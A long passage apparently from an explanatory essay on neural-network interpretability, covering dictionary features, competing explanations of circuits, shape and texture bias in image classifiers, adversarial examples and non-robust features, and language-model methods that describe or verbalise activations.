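Another entry, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee". It was active on "coffee", but also on "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unaltered model went on to write about a coffin, but with the entry weakened, it wrote "casket" instead. So the entry seems to respond to the letters "coff", whatever the word means. Similarly, an entry described as about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

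The dictionary arguably worked in these cases. "Responds to the letters *coff*" is short, uses familiar words and matches both experiments. The earlier description was wrong, but it would have seemed right to anyone who checked it only on texts about coffee.

Accurate descriptions of single entries wouldn't be enough to tell similar entries apart. Layer 18 has five entries whose descriptions mention coffee or cafés, and the researchers chose ten terms to fit each description. If the descriptions captured the differences, each set of terms should activate its matching entry most strongly. That happened for only two of the five sets. Terms such as "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew", chosen for an entry described as about wine and coffee, activated another coffee entry about seven times as strongly as the intended one on the researchers' rescaled measure. The wine-and-coffee entry depended heavily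 on phrases like "cup of". It was active for "cup of poison" but not for "coffee" on its own.

Ronge and colleagues looked at selected examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so their results don't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use these methods where safety is at stake. Image classifiers don't read letters this way, so they won't have the coffin problem, but an entry called "cat" could still respond to something that merely tends to appear with cats. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether deleting an entry removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. The "coff" entry fails the last check if its description is accurate.

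### Several explanations for one network

Squires and Ravikumar (2026) show in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that two sets of concepts can differ even when both fit the activations perfectly. Better training might therefore make dictionaries more alike, but it may not make them identical.

In one example, a network's activations follow one of two patterns, *u* and *v*, each half of the time. One explanation uses two concepts, *a* and *b*. Concept *a* is present in three quarters of the inputs and produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while concept *b* is present in the remaining quarter and always produces *v*. Pattern *u* then occurs in 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the inputs, as it should. A rival explanation gives the same correct result with a concept *c* that is present in half of the inputs and always produces *u*, and a concept *d* that is present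 in the other half and always produces *v*.

Now suppose the pattern is *v*. On the first explanation, *a* and *b* are equally likely to be present. On the second, *d* is certainly present. More data about how often the patterns occur can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same frequencies. This ambiguity also matters in practice. Squires and Ravikumar note that strengthening or weakening a concept affects the activations differently depending on which set of concepts researchers have extracted.

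We can identify the concepts from the data only if we assume something about them in advance. Suppose two concepts vary independently and their values follow the same bell curve. If we plot the two values against each other, the points form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud doesn't change its shape, so we can't tell from the data where the original axes were. But if each concept is usually zero, most of the points away from the centre lie along the two axes, and a rotation would be obvious.

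Squires and Ravikumar turn this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. The theorem uses two sets of assumptions, one about the concepts themselves and one about how concepts produce activations. If the only changes to the concepts that are compatible with both sets are trivial, such as renaming the concepts, then the concepts are uniquely determined.

Preferring few active entries can help to pick out one answer, so it isn't just a matter of taste. But according to Barez and colleagues, a dictionary gives a unique answer only if its directions are also close enough to perpendicular, and they think language models probably don't meet this condition. Recent work retrains a language model together with its dictionary and forces the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the list unique for the retrained model, but the original model may not have a unique list.

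Circuits can have competing explanations too. Suppose a tiny network should output 1 if a picture contains a cat or a dog but not both. Its inputs are *a* for evidence of a cat and *b* for evidence of a dog. One unit computes *a* + *b*. Another computes *a* + *b* − 1 and replaces negative totals with zero. The output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's. A cat alone gives 1 − 0 = 1, and both animals together give 2 − 2 = 0.

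One explanation could be that the first unit detects "cat or dog", the second detects "cat and dog", and the second overrides the first. Another could be that the first unit adds up the evidence for any pet, and the second measures how far the total exceeds one pet. Both accounts are correct for every picture in which each animal is either clearly present or clearly absent, but they differ when the evidence is weak. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, the output is 0.5, and raising *b* to 0.5 raises the output to 1. This fits the second account but is odd under the first, where evidence of a second animal should count against the answer.

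This means there may be no single explanation of how a network recognises a cat, even if we know its every weight, but I don't think it makes the search for a simple explanation hopeless. If two explanations make different predictions, somebody can run the experiment and drop one. Two that agree on everything the network could ever do are both faithful, and people may as well use whichever is easier to follow.

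### Whether a network is just a list of features

Much of the enthusiasm for large dictionaries depends on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, everything a network computes consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand in isolation. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely. There is good evidence, such as the curve detectors and the coffee entry in layer 18, for the weaker claim that networks store many properties of their inputs as directions, but the strong hypothesis is much harder to defend.

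Parts of a calculation can be useful without standing for anything in the picture. A program that counts a cat's legs might store the number 2 halfway through. That isn't the number of legs the cat has, and only someone who knows how the program works could tell what the 2 means. A trained network could contain many such intermediate results. People who name features by looking at the pictures that activate them would probably find these results meaningless.

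A system can also follow a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation, in an essay criticising the idea that a system must explicitly store everything it knows. A pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it contains the rule that the order doesn't matter. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched millions of continuations, and the reason for its choice may not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, a classifier might recognise cats in any posture without having a feature for "posture doesn't matter".

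Another problem is that adding features together loses their arrangement. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that if a representation is just the sum of the features present, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. A simple solution is to give each role its own position. If the chaser comes first, and "cats" has the value 3 and "dogs" the value 2, the two sentences become (3, 2) and (2, 3). In a real network, the values would be long vectors, and stretching and rotation would hide the pattern from anyone reading the numbers.

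McCoy and colleagues found that an equation of this kind closely approximated representations in seven language models and in small networks trained to manipulate lists. When they replaced a network's representations with ones calculated from the equation, the network's behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

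Separate features for "cats that chase" and "cats that are chased" could rescue the list, but this approach would need a feature for every combination of a word and a role. It also fits badly with another of their findings, that the equation worked even when a word had a role it never had in the examples used to fit the equation. So representations may have a structure that people can describe but a plain list of features would miss.

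The best reply to these objections is that features were never supposed to explain a network on their own. Olah and colleagues made separate claims about features and about the circuits that connect them, and described all of them as deliberately speculative. An intermediate result that makes no sense in isolation may make sense once someone reads the weights leading into and out of it. Circuits can also show how features have to be arranged, as when the car unit requires windows above wheels.

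I find this reply convincing as a defence of studying features, but accepting it means giving up the strong hypothesis. Suppose a dictionary of a classifier's last layers has an entry that is active for every cat and nothing else. "The network answers *cat* because its cat feature is active" would be short, plain and faithful, but it would explain almost nothing, because it leaves out how the network determines when to activate that feature. Finding that out would require following the circuit back through the earlier layers, where the features are harder to name and depend on many others.

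## Cues that classifiers use and people overlook

Tracing a circuit back towards the pixels may show that a network's answer "cat" doesn't depend on the features people would name. For example, a network might rely only on fur. The plausible explanation "it has the outline and ears of a cat" would still predict most of its answers on ordinary photographs, because an animal with a cat's outline and ears nearly always has a cat's fur too. To find out which cue matters, researchers need pictures in which the cues disagree or one is missing.

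### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make pictures, including one of a tabby cat with an elephant's skin. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of the time, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Its next guesses were a lemur and a black swan. It had given "tabby cat" 71% for the original photograph.

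The researchers made 1,280 pictures in this way from 16 everyday categories, such as cats, clocks and bottles, and showed them briefly to ten people and to four networks. They then calculated what is now called shape bias, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If 15 of a network's answers to 100 pictures match the shape, 45 match the texture and 40 match neither, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%. The measure ignores the other 40 answers, and a substantial share of the study's pictures were hard for both people and networks.

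| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Even participants told to ignore the shape and go by the texture showed a substantial shape bias.

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that contains the curve detectors and the circuit for dogs' heads. Even if the accounts of those circuits are entirely correct, it doesn't follow that shape usually decides the network's answer.

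The preference for texture seems to come mostly from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. On ordinary photographs, which look quite different, the correct class was still among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time. By the same measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on photographs but only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. So the network can learn to use shape, but ordinary training does little to encourage this because texture works well enough.

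### Recognising a picture from its scraps

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without seeing any large shape. Their BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50, calculate the evidence for every class from each small square patch of a picture separately, then average it over all the patches and apply softmax. Averaging discards the patches' positions, so a BagNet cannot tell whether the ears are above or below the eyes. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle would.

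The network's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet class 87.6% of the time when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The best programs that counted visual words had reached about 75% before neural networks replaced them.

Because the final score is an average, anyone can work out exactly how much each patch contributed. Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that gave the most evidence for a class and found that the network often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch, so fingers do predict "tench" in ImageNet. The network recognised book jackets mainly by their text, and mistook T-shirts and websites with writing on them for books.

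"It's a tench because of the fingers" is a short explanation in ordinary words, and it accurately describes how the network decides. But nobody would have given that explanation after seeing the correct answer "tench" under a picture of a fish. Like the roadside grass that Pomerleau's vehicle steered by, the fingers are easy to see, and people overlook them only because they have nothing to do with what a tench is.

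Ordinary networks don't have to work like this, but Brendel and Bethge found that some come close. They scrambled pictures to destroy the overall shapes but keep the local textures. People found the results much harder to recognise, while the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The effect on VGG-16 of covering several distant parts of a picture was also close to the sum of the effects of covering each part separately, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, which suggests they made more use of how the parts fit together.

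### Removing one cue at a time

These results date from 2018 and 2019, and were commonly summarised as "networks see texture, people see shape". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that summary in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the repainted pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that collects evidence from the whole image. The textures also contained small shapes and colours. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

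Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 pictures from 16 categories. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disturbed local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the accuracy after each change as a percentage of the accuracy on the original pictures.

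| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues removed much of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up the small shapes. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They found a similar pattern when they trained a ResNet-50 further on other collections of photographs, including one of cat and dog breeds.

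However, the two losses aren't directly comparable. The researchers found that the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-by-33-pixel patch would include a seam. Even a BagNet, which ignores arrangement, would probably do badly on such pictures.

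Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count any surface with the same statistics throughout as a texture, and their "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues use the word for fine, repetitive surface detail and would call the outline of each bottle a shape. So although "texture" is a familiar word, two specialists could understand "the network goes by texture" differently and disagree about whether it is true.

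Both studies are consistent with a narrower claim, that older networks trained on ImageNet depended much more than people on small details, whether these are called texture or local shape. Reducing the texture lowered people's accuracy by 2% and the older ResNet-50's by about 20%. Training can change this dependence in convolutional networks, as Geirhos and colleagues had already shown with the repainted pictures. The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table have the same architecture and number of weights, and better training alone raised the figure for disturbed local shape from 28% to 62%.

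### Whether newer classifiers use the same cues as people

Of the 12 networks, CLIP came closest to people on the four measures combined. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions may favour cues related to what a picture means. They also cite earlier research in which image-text models used shape in a more human-like way. But a newer design alone isn't enough. The plain vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, and compact networks such as MobileNetV3 still depended heavily on local shape.

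A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of which cues it uses. On the unaltered pictures, the older ResNet-50 was right 95.4% of the time and CLIP 93.6%. This comparison favours ResNet-50, because the researchers had mostly selected pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with confidence. Some of the newer networks may also have had an advantage on the altered pictures, because modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out or moved.

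Losing the same amount of accuracy doesn't prove that two systems use the same cues either. CLIP and people both kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disturbed, but they could have failed on different pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite studies in which even networks that coped well with distorted pictures made different mistakes from people. The best evidence here suggests only that some newer classifiers respond more like people to a few large changes in a picture, and it doesn't cover changes that people can't see.

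### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People see no difference, but the network's answer changed to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

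Researchers find the pattern with the same calculation as feature visualisation, except that they start from a photograph, raise the score of the wrong class and let each pixel change only slightly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,000 numbers in a small colour picture, each between 0 and 255, and every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing each number by 1, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 15 to it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.04. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Buckner reports that researchers traced part of the problem to networks behaving too much like one on unusual inputs.

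People can sometimes respond to these cues too. Buckner mentions an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a cat so that people who saw it only briefly often took it for a dog. In another, people guessed better than chance which labels networks had given to apparently meaningless patterns.

An adversarial example that fools one network often fools others too, even into giving the same wrong answer. This would be strange if adversarial examples exploited accidents of one network's training, as many researchers thought at first.

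### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint patterns do help to predict the class. They define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. If the label is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, a feature is useful when the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an opponent makes the worst possible change to every picture, within a limit chosen in advance. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

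For example, a feature for pointed ears might average 0.8 on cats and −0.8 on dogs, so its usefulness is 0.8. If an invisible change can shift it by at most 0.1, its usefulness stays at 0.7 or more, and it is robust. A faint pattern might average 0.6 on cats and −0.6 on dogs, but an invisible change can shift it by 1, which can lower its usefulness to −0.4 and make it point to the wrong animal. Suppose a network adds the ear feature to twice the faint pattern. A typical cat scores 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. After an attack on both features, the same cat scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the network answers "dog", though the cat's ears look the same.

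Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people notice it. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Their main experiment tested whether such patterns exist in real pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and birds, and a reduced version of ImageNet. They picked a new class for each training picture, changed the picture invisibly so that an ordinary network would output that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

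| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new classes picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, although its figures are the lowest. A fixed rule might label every picture of a bird "cat" and every picture of a cat "deer". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would label real birds "cat" and real cats "deer", and would do worse than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that gets real cats right must have learned "cat" from the faint patterns that the researchers had added to the birds.

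In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the patterns instead. They trained a network to resist adversarial examples, then rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features this network used. New networks trained on the rebuilt pictures classified well and resisted many attacks, even though they had no training in resisting them. So the vulnerability depends on what the training pictures contain as well as on how the network learns from them.

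These experiments matter for the simple story because the new network learned something true about cats that nobody looking at the training pictures could have pointed to. Every visible sign of a cat in those pictures came with the wrong label, yet the network could recognise cats it had never seen.

### Features and bugs

The journal *Distill* published several replies to this work. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations in the random-label version can add a little information about ordinary, visible features. That may account for a small part of the 63.3%, but not for the result with a fixed rule, where visible features point to the wrong class.

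Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a weakness in the definition. Adding a useless, fragile number to the ears feature would produce a mixture that counts as useful but non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the ears. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but reply that such mixtures can't explain the experiment. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a new network would learn to connect the ears with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures.

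Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He searched for changes to pictures that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting values, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. Networks trained on his altered pictures got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. On 75.9% they gave the label attached to similar-looking training pictures, such as "cat" for a bird.

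Even with standard adversarial examples, his results were more mixed than the original ones. Under one limit on the changes, new networks gave the correct answer for 33.2% of ordinary pictures, and for 27.3% they gave the answer expected if they had learned from the visible content of the altered pictures. Under another limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. So the networks learned from both kinds of feature, and which kind had more influence depended on how the researchers had altered the pictures.

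Engstrom and colleagues agree that bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs wouldn't make networks immune to adversarial examples, because the useful patterns would remain. Nakkiran's result also strengthens their account of why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since the ones without useful features hardly carried over.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to superposition. In the toy layer that stored three features in two units, any "car front" activation lowered the "cat face" reading. Many small disturbances like this could add up to a wrong answer, even if none of them were a sign of a cat or a dog. Superposition could well explain some adversarial examples, but on its own it would not easily explain why a network can learn to recognise real cats from altered pictures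 of birds.

### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern that helps to predict the class isn't necessarily a property of cats. Buckner argues that the debate has treated signal and noise as the only possibilities and neglected artefacts, which arise from the way a system processes its input. Lens flare, for example, can help a viewer work out where the light in a photograph came from, even though the streaks and rings weren't in the scene. Some of the faint patterns could likewise be by-products of how networks process pictures, and these by-products happen to go with certain classes.

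Other patterns could be real but imperceptible to humans. Many birds have a kind of colour receptor that people lack, and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. People's failure to see a pattern is therefore no reason to dismiss it.

To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices in a network produce which patterns, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. He would also ask whether scientists can use a pattern to influence the thing they study. Lens flare fails this last test, because removing it from a photograph has no effect on the lamp that caused it. Adversarial examples carry over between networks, which is some evidence that the patterns are real, but those networks often share a basic design and similar training pictures, so they could share artefacts as well.

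Buckner is mainly concerned with whether scientists should rely on such patterns, for instance when a network predicts how a protein folds. Whether the patterns are real matters less for explaining the network itself, because a faithful explanation has to mention any artefact that the network's answer depends on.

### Stories about things nobody sees

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentions only the cat's ears may pass a fair test, because covering the ears lowers the "cat" score. But adding a faint pattern to the image could change the label to "dog" even with the ears untouched.

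Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The explanation based on ears could be largely behaviourally faithful on ordinary photographs, where ears and faint patterns nearly always indicate the same label, without being explanatorily faithful.

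One way to make a network easier to explain is to train it on adversarial examples, which discourages it from using fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues note that the pixels such networks are most sensitive to tend to make more sense to people. But the fragile patterns carry real information, so giving them up usually makes the network somewhat less accurate. The explanation would also apply only to the new network, not to the one somebody originally wanted to understand.

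For the original network, the difficulty is more in finding the right words than in the length of the explanation. "It adds up the visible parts of the animal and a faint pattern spread across the picture" is a single sentence, but it doesn't tell a listener what to look for. A clearer description might become possible, because a feature counts as non-robust if a small enough change can reverse it, whether or not people can describe it. Engstrom and colleagues credit Goh with a first step towards displaying such features, for very simple classifiers. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they have a word for it and instruments that detect it, so they can use it to explain why a bee lands on one flower and not another.

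## Describing learned features in words, and concepts that have no word

A description of a feature is useful if a reader can tell from it which inputs will activate the feature. Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand, one unit at a time. That is no longer practical, because a sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features for a single layer. Researchers now use language models to write most of the descriptions and do much of the checking.

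### Writing a description and scoring it

The standard procedure first runs many inputs through the network and picks out those that activate a unit most strongly. A language model writes a short description based on these inputs. A second language model gets the description and some further inputs, without the activations, and predicts how strongly each input will activate the unit. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if the predictions are no better than guesses.

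Suppose a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, as one in InceptionV1 does, and the first model labels it "cat". The second model then predicts 1 for every picture of a cat and 0 for everything else. The table also shows its predictions from two other descriptions.

| Picture | Activation | "Cat" | "Cat face" | "Cat face or car front" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
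| Another cat facing the camera | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat from behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

For "cat", the predictions average 0.6 and the activations 4.8. The first picture's prediction is 0.4 above average and its activation is 4.2 above average, which gives a product of 1.68. The products for all five pictures add up to 2.6. Dividing this by 9.7, the largest total possible for numbers with this much spread, gives a score of 0.27. The label wrongly includes the cat seen from behind, which the unit ignores, and leaves out cars, which the unit responds to. Correcting the first mistake raises the score to 0.76, and correcting both raises it to 0.99.

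Bills and colleagues made this procedure popular in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The scores were generally very low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only 1,000 of the 307,200 units, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. They also point out that a high score is hard to interpret, because the predicting model is opaque too and may do well through its own skill at matching patterns. A low score is just as ambiguous, since the unit may have several meanings, the description may be poor, or the predicting model may have misapplied a good one.

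Researchers have since applied the procedure to features learned by sparse autoencoders and added other tests. In one, the second model predicts only whether a text would activate the feature. In another, researchers strengthen the feature and check whether the network's output changes as the description implies. The wording of a description varies with the prompt and the language model used to write it.

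The best-known early methods for image networks are MILAN (2022) and CLIP-Dissect (2023). Both describe what the regions that most activate a unit have in common. Unlike Network Dissection, they aren't limited to a fixed dictionary of concepts, so they could in principle produce a label such as "whiskers that point left" where Network Dissection could only produce "cat".

### Why the strongest examples flatter a description

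Suppose 1,000 photographs of cat faces each activate a unit above 8, while 5,000 photographs of car fronts each activate it at around 7. The 20 strongest examples will all be cats, so a model given only those will label the unit "cat" or "cat face", although most of the photographs that activate the unit show cars.

The scoring can repeat this mistake. If researchers test the label "cat" on some of the strongest examples and a few random pictures, they might use the two cats facing the camera and the teapot from the table. The correlation on these three pictures is 0.99, compared with 0.27 on all five, because the test leaves out both pictures that the label gets wrong.

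The strongest examples also can't show that a description is too broad, because they all activate the unit. A cat that leaves it inactive will never be among them. Feldhus and Kopf cite Bills and colleagues' observation that language models often produce overly general summaries, and choosing examples this way does nothing to counter that tendency.

The word "curve" fits the strong responses of InceptionV1's curve units much better than the weak ones, and someone who looked only at the strongest examples wouldn't notice the difference.

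The description also depends on which inputs researchers use. If they test a unit only on photographs of pets, they will never discover that it also responds to cars, and every check on those photographs will support the label "cat face". They can partly address this by including examples from the whole range of activations and near misses such as cats from behind and the backs of cars.

Some newer methods, such as NeuronScope, can give a unit more than one description. That would suit the unit in the table, but each extra description makes the explanation longer. At the extreme, a list of every picture that activates the unit would score perfectly on those pictures but wouldn't help anyone predict whether a new picture will activate it.

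A description with a perfect correlation score may still explain little about how the network decides. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, set out three conditions for activations to represent a property such as "cat". The activations must carry information about whether there is a cat. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, so that copying them into the network's processing of a dog picture makes it more likely to answer "cat". The correlation score tests only the first condition.

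### Names tied to the decision

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect describe units without testing whether the named concept is responsible for a prediction. Other methods find directions that do affect the prediction but don't name them. Akash and colleagues try to find such directions and name them without retraining the classifier.

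Their method starts by having a language model propose 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers" for a cat. A filter removes phrases that reveal the class name or nearly repeat one another. To locate each phrase in a picture, a program draws a small red circle at one position after another, typically on a 7 by 7 grid, and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked picture fits the phrase. This gives a rough map for each phrase, such as one showing where the ears are.

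The method then connects these maps to the classifier's activations by finding a direction for each phrase. The directions are chosen so that their sum, with each multiplied by its phrase's value on the map, reproduces the activations at every position as closely as possible. Suppose the layer has two units, and their activations are 4 and 0 where the map shows only ears, and 1 and 3 where it shows only whiskers. The direction for ears is then (4, 0) and the direction for whiskers is (1, 3). If a position in a new picture has activations of 4.5 and 1.5, the method breaks them down into 1 times the ears direction plus 0.5 times the whiskers direction. This last step depends only on the classifier's activations and doesn't use CLIP.

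Akash and colleagues tested the result by adding concepts back in order of importance and measuring how well the classifier's performance recovered. They also deleted concepts and measured how much performance fell. These are the results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, where higher is better on both tests.

| Method | Has names | Adding concepts | Deleting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps from phrases | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
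| Same method with learned maps instead | No | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE, the strongest rival | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |

So starting from words made this method much better at finding directions that matter to the classifier. But FACE did slightly better on deletion without any names, which suggests that part of what the classifier uses doesn't fit the 25 phrases. Using 100 phrases raised the deletion score to 0.956 and using 10 lowered it to 0.860, so again a more accurate description has to be longer.

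On photographs of the retina, however, the named concepts scored 0.954 on deletion and FACE only 0.863. Akash and colleagues think this is because the signs of eye disease appear in small, distinct places. The one-minute rule for sexing chicks worked for much the same reason.

These scores are good evidence for the directions but weaker for the words. A direction is named "pointy ears" because it fits the places where CLIP found pointy ears. If the classifier responds to the fur on the ears rather than to their shape, the method will find a direction for fur and label it "pointy ears", and deleting that direction will still make "cat" less likely. To find out which word is right, we would need pictures in which the two cues disagree, such as the cat with an elephant's skin.

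The method also depends on the language model proposing the right phrases. The proposals can include background and context, but for the tench they would have to include the fingers of the angler holding it. If "fingers" isn't on the list, the method has to spread those activations over whichever phrases fit best.

### Language models that put activations into words

A language model can also be used to read activations directly, though researchers have developed this approach mainly for the activations of other language models. Barez and colleagues describe an early method called Patchscopes, which uses a prompt made of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat" and "135 → 135", followed by a question mark. Researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the one they want to read. The model then tends to continue the pattern by writing a word for what the inserted activation represents.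 But it was not trained on activations inserted this way, so it may lose or distort some of the information.

LatentQA trains a model, called a verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains an activation, a question about it and the right answer. In one example, the activation comes from a model that has just read an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question is how the assistant writes its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. After enough examples, the verbaliser should be able to answer questions about activations it has never seen.

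Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on more varied tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and found that this consistently improved them. They also tested verbalisers on models unlike those in the training examples. One such model played Taboo, a game in which it had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The verbaliser identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

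However, a verbaliser can give a correct answer without explaining anything. It may reconstruct the text that the first model was reading and answer from that. If the text contains hints about leaves and branches, any good language model could guess "tree". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers with models that had no access to the activations, and found that on some tasks the descriptions of activations seemed to provide nothing that a verbaliser couldn't get from the input. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found such failures to be severe and common. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training data and feeds in activations from several layers, but reports that this problem still makes verbalisers hard to evaluate.

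A verbaliser for an image classifier would face the same problem. It could detect from the activations that the picture shows a cat, then output "because of the whiskers" based on general facts about cats from its training. Its explanations would be evidence about the classifier only if they changed when the classifier relied on something else, such as fur, to classify the same picture.

### How much a model can put into words

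In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its own activity a language model can report. They studied several versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last step scores every token as a possible continuation. The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect these scores, for the next token and for later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "cat" by 0.2 in one text, by 0.1 in another and not at all in a third, the average effect is 1 per unit of activation. Repeating this for every activation gives each token a direction in the layer. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "cat", the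 model is ready to use the word, even if it never does.

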